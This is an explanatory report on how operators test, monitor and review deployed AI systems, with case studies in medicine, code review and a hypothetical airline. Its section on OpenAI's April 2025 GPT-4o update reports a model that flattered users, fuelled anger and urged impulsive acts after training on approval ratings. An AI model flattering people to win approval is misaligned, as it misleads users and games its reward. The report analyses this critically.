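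Both studies also concern tests that developers ran or commissioned, so neither can show what a hospital gains by testing a device on its own patients. That would take a randomised comparison of hospitals, which neither study included. A test lowers the error rate only if the operator acts on the result, by moving a threshold, limiting what the system is used for or deciding not to launch.

### An update that testers liked

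Two AI companies have published incident reports on faults that got through their tests. Both build models and run products that use them, so they were operators here as well as developers. Each report was written by the company at fault, but both are unusually detailed.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

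OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The automated evaluations had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares the results with the old version's. A few expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' vague unease.

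The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used to train the model. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training this version, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win users' approval will naturally do well on a test that measures approval, even if the test also looks at users' preferences and patterns of use, as this one did. OpenAI says only that the test lacked the right signals, but it seems to have failed for the same reason that two similar models are poor checks on each other.

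Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they did harm in combination. That is a reason to test the exact configuration that will be released.

Monitoring after the release worked much faster than the tests before it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

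OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one. These promises are sensible, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before the update, while it was live or after the rollback, so outsiders can't tell how much the new tests would have caught.

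### Bugs that looked like bad luck

A fault that affects everybody shows up in days, but one that affects a few requests in a thousand can last for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened in the summer of 2025 with bugs in the servers and software that run its Claude models.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of the requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer documents, and the answers got worse. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributes traffic among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration in late August made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed. Removing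 it exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

Users had been complaining about Claude since early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late in the month, when they became more frequent and it opened an investigation. Its benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also varied between models and platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with an ordinary traffic change.

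The bug was hard to detect in its early phase. Suppose the airline's assistant runs on the affected model and normally gets 5% of requests wrong, but gets half wrong when they go to the wrong server. (The last figure is invented, since Anthropic gives none.) With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.36%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, the airline would have to check about 60,000 decisions from before the bug and as many from after it began. With 16% misrouted, the error rate rises to 12.2%, and about 230 decisions from each period are enough.

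Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. A tester who ran 300 trials in a few long conversations might therefore have met the bug constantly or not at all. The 3/*n* formula would not apply to those trials, because it assumes that misrouted requests turn up at random.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it committed to running them continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters. User complaints remained an important source of warning, though, and also led Anthropic to the faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026.

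Airlines and other businesses that use Claude had little official information to go on. On September 12, more than five weeks after the routing error began, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had identified the root causes. How much a business was affected also depended on where it bought access. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, but not because of any care the customers there had taken.

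### Drift and unannounced updates

A system that passed every test can still get worse because the cases it handles change or because the system itself changes. Engineers call a change in the cases drift. At the airline, new fare types would cause drift, and so would a strike that filled the queue with unusual claims.

Drift affected the sepsis alarm in 2020. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts that April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model may have been mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis. But the patients were also much sicker than usual, and even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of staff. A jump in the number of alerts shows that something has changed, but someone has to check a sample of them to learn whether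 the model has become less accurate.

Operators have a harder time seeing changes to the system when the developer makes them. Yang and colleagues found that a new version of a model can stop behaving in ways that an operator relied on, and OpenAI released its April 2025 update without announcing it. Many developers let business customers stay on an exact version of a model, which guards against such changes until the developer retires that version. Staying on one version would not have helped against Anthropic's bugs, because the model was the same and the fault was in the servers.

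An operator can detect both kinds of change with two sets of cases. The airline keeps a fixed set of, say, 500 past requests with agreed answers and reruns it every week. Staff also check a fresh sample of live decisions. If live errors rise but the score on the fixed set stays the same, the requests have probably changed. If both get worse, the system has probably changed, and the airline should ask the developer what happened or go back to an earlier version. The airline also has to update the fixed set when a change such as a new refund policy makes some of its answers wrong.

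The scores will also vary by chance, because a model may answer the same request differently on different days. Before launch, the airline should run the fixed set several times to learn how much variation is normal. Otherwise it will either investigate random changes or, as Anthropic did in August, mistake a fault for random variation.

To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in errors from 2% to 3%, the airline must check about 3,800 live decisions before the change and 3,800 after. Counts that need no expert judgement can give an earlier warning. At almost no cost, the airline can track the average refund, the number of complaints, and the shares of requests approved and passed to clerks every day. Hospitals can count how many alerts staff respond to. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis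 alerts in 2023.

When the airline knows that an update is coming, it can compare the old and new versions with much less work by having both decide the same requests. If they disagree on 40 of 1,000 requests, staff need to examine only those 40 to learn which version makes fewer mistakes. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, but these don't affect the choice between them.

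## Human review of the system's outputs

Tests before launch and monitoring afterwards cover samples of the system's outputs. For decisions that matter, many operators also have a person read each output before it takes effect. In the airline example, the value of this review depended on the share of errors the clerks caught, which fell from 60% to 20% when they grew complacent. Those figures were invented, but some experiments have found differences as large.

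### Why reviewers miss errors

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searching for targets missed 7% of them when they appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

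Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as one set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the everyday setting.

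A better model's remaining errors are therefore harder to catch simply because they are rarer. Suppose 1% of the assistant's decisions are wrong and the clerks, like Wolfe's volunteers, miss 30% of those. Their review does more good than harm only if they wrongly change fewer than about 0.7% of the correct decisions.

Reviewers also usually see the machine's answer before forming their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

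| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The last column is in effect a detection rate. The middle one shows that the radiologists also overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the formula for the final error rate gives about 38% for the inexperienced group, who would have done better to accept everything. The very experienced group comes out at about 29%, barely better than the suggestions alone. (No hospital would knowingly buy a product that is wrong three times in ten, so these totals don't describe real screening.)

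*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Here too, the system's wrong advice harmed people's judgements most when they saw it before making their own.

Reviewers may be no more likely to correct an AI system's large errors than its small ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, a 2024 experiment, people supervised an algorithm that estimated how well others had performed. They adjusted 64% of its recommendations when the error was small and 60% when it was large, and they made smaller adjustments to the large errors.

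Language models may make errors harder to catch, because their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. Omissions are a better-established problem. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, points out that a reader can compare a written sentence with what happened, but can notice an omission only by remembering what was left out.

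Lack of time presumably makes all this worse, since checking takes much longer than accepting. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. But none of the experiments above varied the time allowed, so they can't show how quickly detection falls as reviewers get less time.

### Too little trust

Automation bias is not universal, and some reviewers give an AI system's output too little weight, as clinicians do when they ignore correct alerts. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

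Doctors did not seem to copy the chatbot's assessments in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients. The researchers tried to train a classifier to tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's assessment, and it did little better than guessing. The trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught errors in the assessments, because the researchers did not plant any.

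Reviewers' trust in the system affects both kinds of error they make. A reviewer who accepts nearly everything catches few wrong outputs but also spoils few correct ones, while a habitual sceptic catches more wrong outputs and spoils more correct ones. Whether more scepticism is better therefore depends on whether the reviewers are better judges than the system.

### People and AI together, compared with the better of the two

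The largest manually compiled survey of this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the meta-analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

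The combinations did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and this second comparison varied a great deal with the task:

| Combination compared with the better of human and AI | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
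| Human alone better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI alone better than human alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks may be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but results on creative tasks did differ significantly from results on decisions. Most jobs that operators give to reviewers, such as handling refund requests, are decisions.

One team's experiments illustrate the last two rows. Its AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds, an error rate of 27%. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so human involvement raised the error rate to 31%. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, which cut the error rate to 10%.

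Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, which researchers had studied far more, made no significant difference.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations. Its baseline is whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone, and this tends to be too high because luck partly decides which one that is. An operator also has to measure both before it knows which is better. When the law or professional rules require a human decision, the useful comparison is with the human alone, and the combinations did well against that baseline.

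In October 2026, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis*. It covered only generative AI and used an almost entirely new set of studies, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes and its interval overlaps the 2024 interval, so it doesn't show that combinations have got worse.

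Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each main stage, and a second agent, built on a different family of models, checked a larger sample. The researchers concede that the two agents may make the same mistakes, but the main result matches what people found by hand in 2024, which makes a large error less likely.

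### Doctors who received wrong advice

These averages mix good AI advice with bad. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues isolated the effect of bad advice in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

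Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. The adjusted loss was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7) for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis.

The scores cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points per faulty case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably even larger among those who did.

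The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point difference harder to interpret. A doctor who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would still have lacked the help that the other group received. The difference therefore includes both the missing help and the damage from following bad advice, in unknown proportions. Half the cases also contained errors, a much higher rate than a doctor would normally meet, which could have made the participants more suspicious than usual.

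Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to improve doctors' review of AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings of the advice by three models from different families. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

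This trial is direct evidence that reliability depends on the people who deploy the system, since both groups had the same model with the same errors, and only the presentation differed. It can't separate the effects of the two aids. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because a researcher planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, and the three other models may easily spot planted errors. Other models are more likely to share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, and then the light could be green when it should be red.

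### Which opinion comes first

A good model may help little if an operator simply makes it available. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, published in 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases each. Half of the doctors had access to a language model, and their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without access. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

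Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors and the model worked together. In a system prompt, they instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess the case independently, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. One group of 27 doctors had the AI's opinion from the start. The other 43 doctors first answered with ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the system and decided whether to revise them.

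Doctors who used the AI before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first and then used the AI scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The paper gives the model's score alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and neither group scored higher than the model.

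The comparison with 75% is weaker than it looks, because no separate group worked without AI throughout. Doctors in the second group got a second look at each case as well as the AI's opinion, and the second look alone might have helped a bit. Doctors' greater experience with generative AI could also partly explain the improvement over the earlier trial, since only 8% of those in the later trial had never used it, against 32% in the earlier one. A better model is an unlikely explanation, because the model alone scored about the same in both trials.

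Seeing the AI's answer first did no harm in Everett's trial. The advice was usually better than the doctors' own first answers, so relying on it was mostly a good idea. Agudo and colleagues found that seeing the answer first was very damaging, but they tested what happens when the advice is wrong. An airline deciding whether its clerks should see the assistant's answer before or after forming their own needs to know whether the assistant is usually more accurate than they are.

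Even so, this kind of review made some results worse. When doctors saw the AI's opinion second, their score on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

More surprisingly, the doctor's answers also influenced the model. The prompt instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but the software had already included them in the model's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's "independent" list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. A model that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is a poor check on them. The operator can make the software withhold the doctor's answers until the model has finished its own analysis, which is a stronger remedy than rewording the prompt.

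### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence that a review procedure can work in ordinary practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or the normal one, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

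| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The detection figures in the first row come from an earlier report on the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. That reduction implies that about 12% of the mammograms still had two readers. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

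Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best available count of what screening missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer, with "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was not much worse and had set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers, so the trial succeeded by a narrow margin.

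Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent within two years. The next screening would probably have found many of them, and finding them earlier is a benefit. Others may never have caused harm, but the European experts think such overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

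The trial compared a whole procedure with reading without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. But it shows that an operator can use one reader instead of two for most cases without finding fewer cancers, if the operator has a good way of choosing which cases need two.

That choice depends on the software. In a Norwegian study of past screenings, *Performance across different versions* found that the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening a score of 10, while a newer version gave 93.5% of them that score. Under the same reading rule, the newer version would reduce the share of these cancers that get only one reader from about 13% to 6.5%.

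*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram with a high AI score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This avoids the problem Dratsch found, in which the AI's suggestions sway radiologists' readings, but two radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

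### Twice as much code to review

Swedish radiologists had less to read after AI arrived, but programmers often have more. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the product.

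Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The company's total volume tripled, but the number of people who reviewed code grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

| Share of pull requests (%) | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
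| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 84 |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer with twice the work and no extra comments has probably not read everything as carefully as before, although an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

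*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

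### What revert rates can show

The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 91% of pull requests early on and 85% later, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests.

A stable revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden disaster. If the new code had regularly broken the product, engineers would have undone many more changes, and He and colleagues would have seen the increase. They conclude roughly this and nothing more.

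The revert rate can stay the same while reviewers miss more errors. Reverts, like recalls of medical devices, depend on someone noticing a fault, and engineers may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, leaving faults in 2% of all changes. If colleagues later notice and revert a tenth of these, the revert rate is 0.2%. If reviewers catch only 30%, faults remain in 3.5% of changes, but the revert rate is still about 0.2% if colleagues notice and revert only 6% of them. That drop from 10% to 6% is quite possible when fewer people have read the code.

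A rate also doesn't show growth in the total number of faults. Even if the share of faulty changes had stayed the same, a company that merged three times as many changes would have about three times as many faults to deal with.

Bug fixes are at least as informative as reverts, and the figures for them are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones, and the company's records don't show which. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the measure leaves out any fault that took longer to surface or that another developer repaired.

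### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers need to judge the cases they see better than the system does, as people did with the birds but not with the hotel reviews. It helps if they have information the system lacks. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, an unusually large improvement. Errors in those notes were common, and a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said. An airline clerk has that kind of advantage only if the screen shows the booking and the fare rule as well as the assistant's summary.

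Errors also have to be frequent enough in the queue for people to keep looking for them. The results of Wolfe and Evans imply that people who read everything are less likely to keep looking. Under MASAI's rule, the mammograms most likely to show cancer got extra attention, and an airline could send its clerks only the doubtful requests. It would still need to check a random sample of the rest, in case the score that picks out doubtful requests is wrong.

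If review is meant to provide a second opinion, the operator has to make sure that the reviewer and the system each reach an answer before seeing the other's. In Everett's trial, the opinion the doctors got from the AI was less independent than they thought, despite a clear instruction in the prompt. ScreenTrustCAD kept the opinions separate by not showing radiologists the AI's result. When the system is known to be more accurate than its reviewers, though, showing them its answer first may do no harm and can even help.

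Review also has to keep up with the volume of output. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through unread. Otherwise, reviewers decide this themselves by quietly approving changes they haven't read.

An operator can't judge how well its own reviewers are doing from any of this, or from revert rates or customer complaints. The airline can find out with Evans's method, by planting 100 wrong decisions in the clerks' normal queue over several months and making sure that none reaches a customer. If the clerks catch 60, their detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones, or the measured rate will be too high. The airline also has to recheck a sample of the decisions that clerks overturned, to learn how many were right.

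## Training staff and getting rules followed

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to review its clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The clinicians examine patients and make the decisions, and the model reads their notes and warns them of possible mistakes. A warning prevents an error only if the clinician acts on it, so the detection rate is the share of errors that the model flags multiplied by the share of those flags that lead to a correction. If the model flags 60% of errors and clinicians correct half of those, the detection rate is 30%. The operator can raise the second share by changing how its staff work, without changing the model.

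*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tried this in early 2025. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year in practice, and handles everything from coughs to chest pain.

### Green, yellow and red

An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda checked 100 of its answers and found none harmful, but clinicians had often ignored correct advice.

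The second version, called AI Consult, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes one part of the patient's record and moves to the next, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and the reasons for it. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a serious risk to the patient, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

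Penda set the alert levels in the prompt, mainly by giving the model examples of each colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't sensibly choose tests without them. In early trials, the model also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' way of working too drastically, so Penda made the alert level more lenient. The model also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Clinicians who get too many alerts of this kind start to ignore all alerts.

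The timing of the check also mattered. Penda considered running it when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming.

### A month of training, then coaching

On January 30, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, chosen at random. For the others it ran in shadow mode, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received. The study compares 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't, over almost 40,000 visits. (The paper gives a total of 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Someone seems to have swapped two digits.)

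In the first month, clinicians got initial training but no organised follow-up. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of some part of the record was still red. At the start of that month, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were good.

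Managers began following up on March 1. Respected colleagues at each clinic, called peer champions, explained how they used the tool and coached others. Training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Each clinician received their left-in-red rate and their decile among colleagues, and many were surprised by the results. Managers publicly recognised those who did well. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient left for the pharmacy, too late for a warning to help.

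The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it.

To measure errors, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Relative reduction in errors (%) | First month, training only | March 1 to April 18, with coaching |
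|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7 (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8 (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8 (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3 (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4 (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0 (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3 (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7 (6.8 to 18.3) |

The main results are reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors in the second period. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together these figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. This means the raters still judged treatment to be flawed in about half of visits.

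### How much the coaching did

Coaching accounts for some unknown part of the improvement, because the trial randomised which clinicians had the tool but could not randomise the comparison between the two periods. During the first month, Penda also rewrote prompts and fixed a serious slowdown, after which the model answered in under three seconds on average. At first, red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen. An infant with fever and low oxygen died that month after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. By March, clinicians also had a month's practice with the tool. Penda could have measured the effect of coaching by coaching only a random half of the clinicians who had AI Consult.

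Korom and colleagues say that the tool's effect was significantly greater in the second period, but their intervals only partly support this. If nothing had changed between the periods, a gap as large as the one for treatment errors would still arise about one time in 14, and a gap as large as the one for diagnosis nearly one time in five. Only the change in history-taking passes the usual 5% test, and only narrowly. This calculation also ignores that visits to the same clinician tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

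The left-in-red rates are better evidence that behaviour changed, because the gap between the groups became so wide and the rate among clinicians without the tool hardly changed. The coaching didn't work on everybody, though. Clinicians who were among the best at resolving alerts went from leaving 20% of visits in red to none, but those with the worst rates slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest in the tool.

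OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and advised on the tool's development. Several of its employees are co-authors, and it selected the doctors who rated the visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits the results to a capable model, a tool that fitted the clinicians' work and active deployment, and adds that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". This conclusion favours a company that sells models, and the study doesn't establish it, because every clinician with AI Consult had the same model. The raters also found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits that ended with a green light for diagnosis. Some of these may be differences of opinion, because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. But unless nearly all of them are, a better model could still catch many errors.

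### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a second study, which began in the same network four days after the first ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

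The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Treatment failed for 102 (2.2%) of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 (2.0%) of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial shows no clear effect.

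The raw rate of treatment failure is slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds are lower. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If busy clinics like that one have more failures, a raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is reasonable, and the researchers planned their analysis around it, but any apparent benefit depends on it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and a reader could easily miss that the raw rate did not fall.

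Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

The same panel of doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Sometimes a clinician had good reason to override an alert. One in the earlier study complained that the tool went red whenever they prescribed an injection, even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

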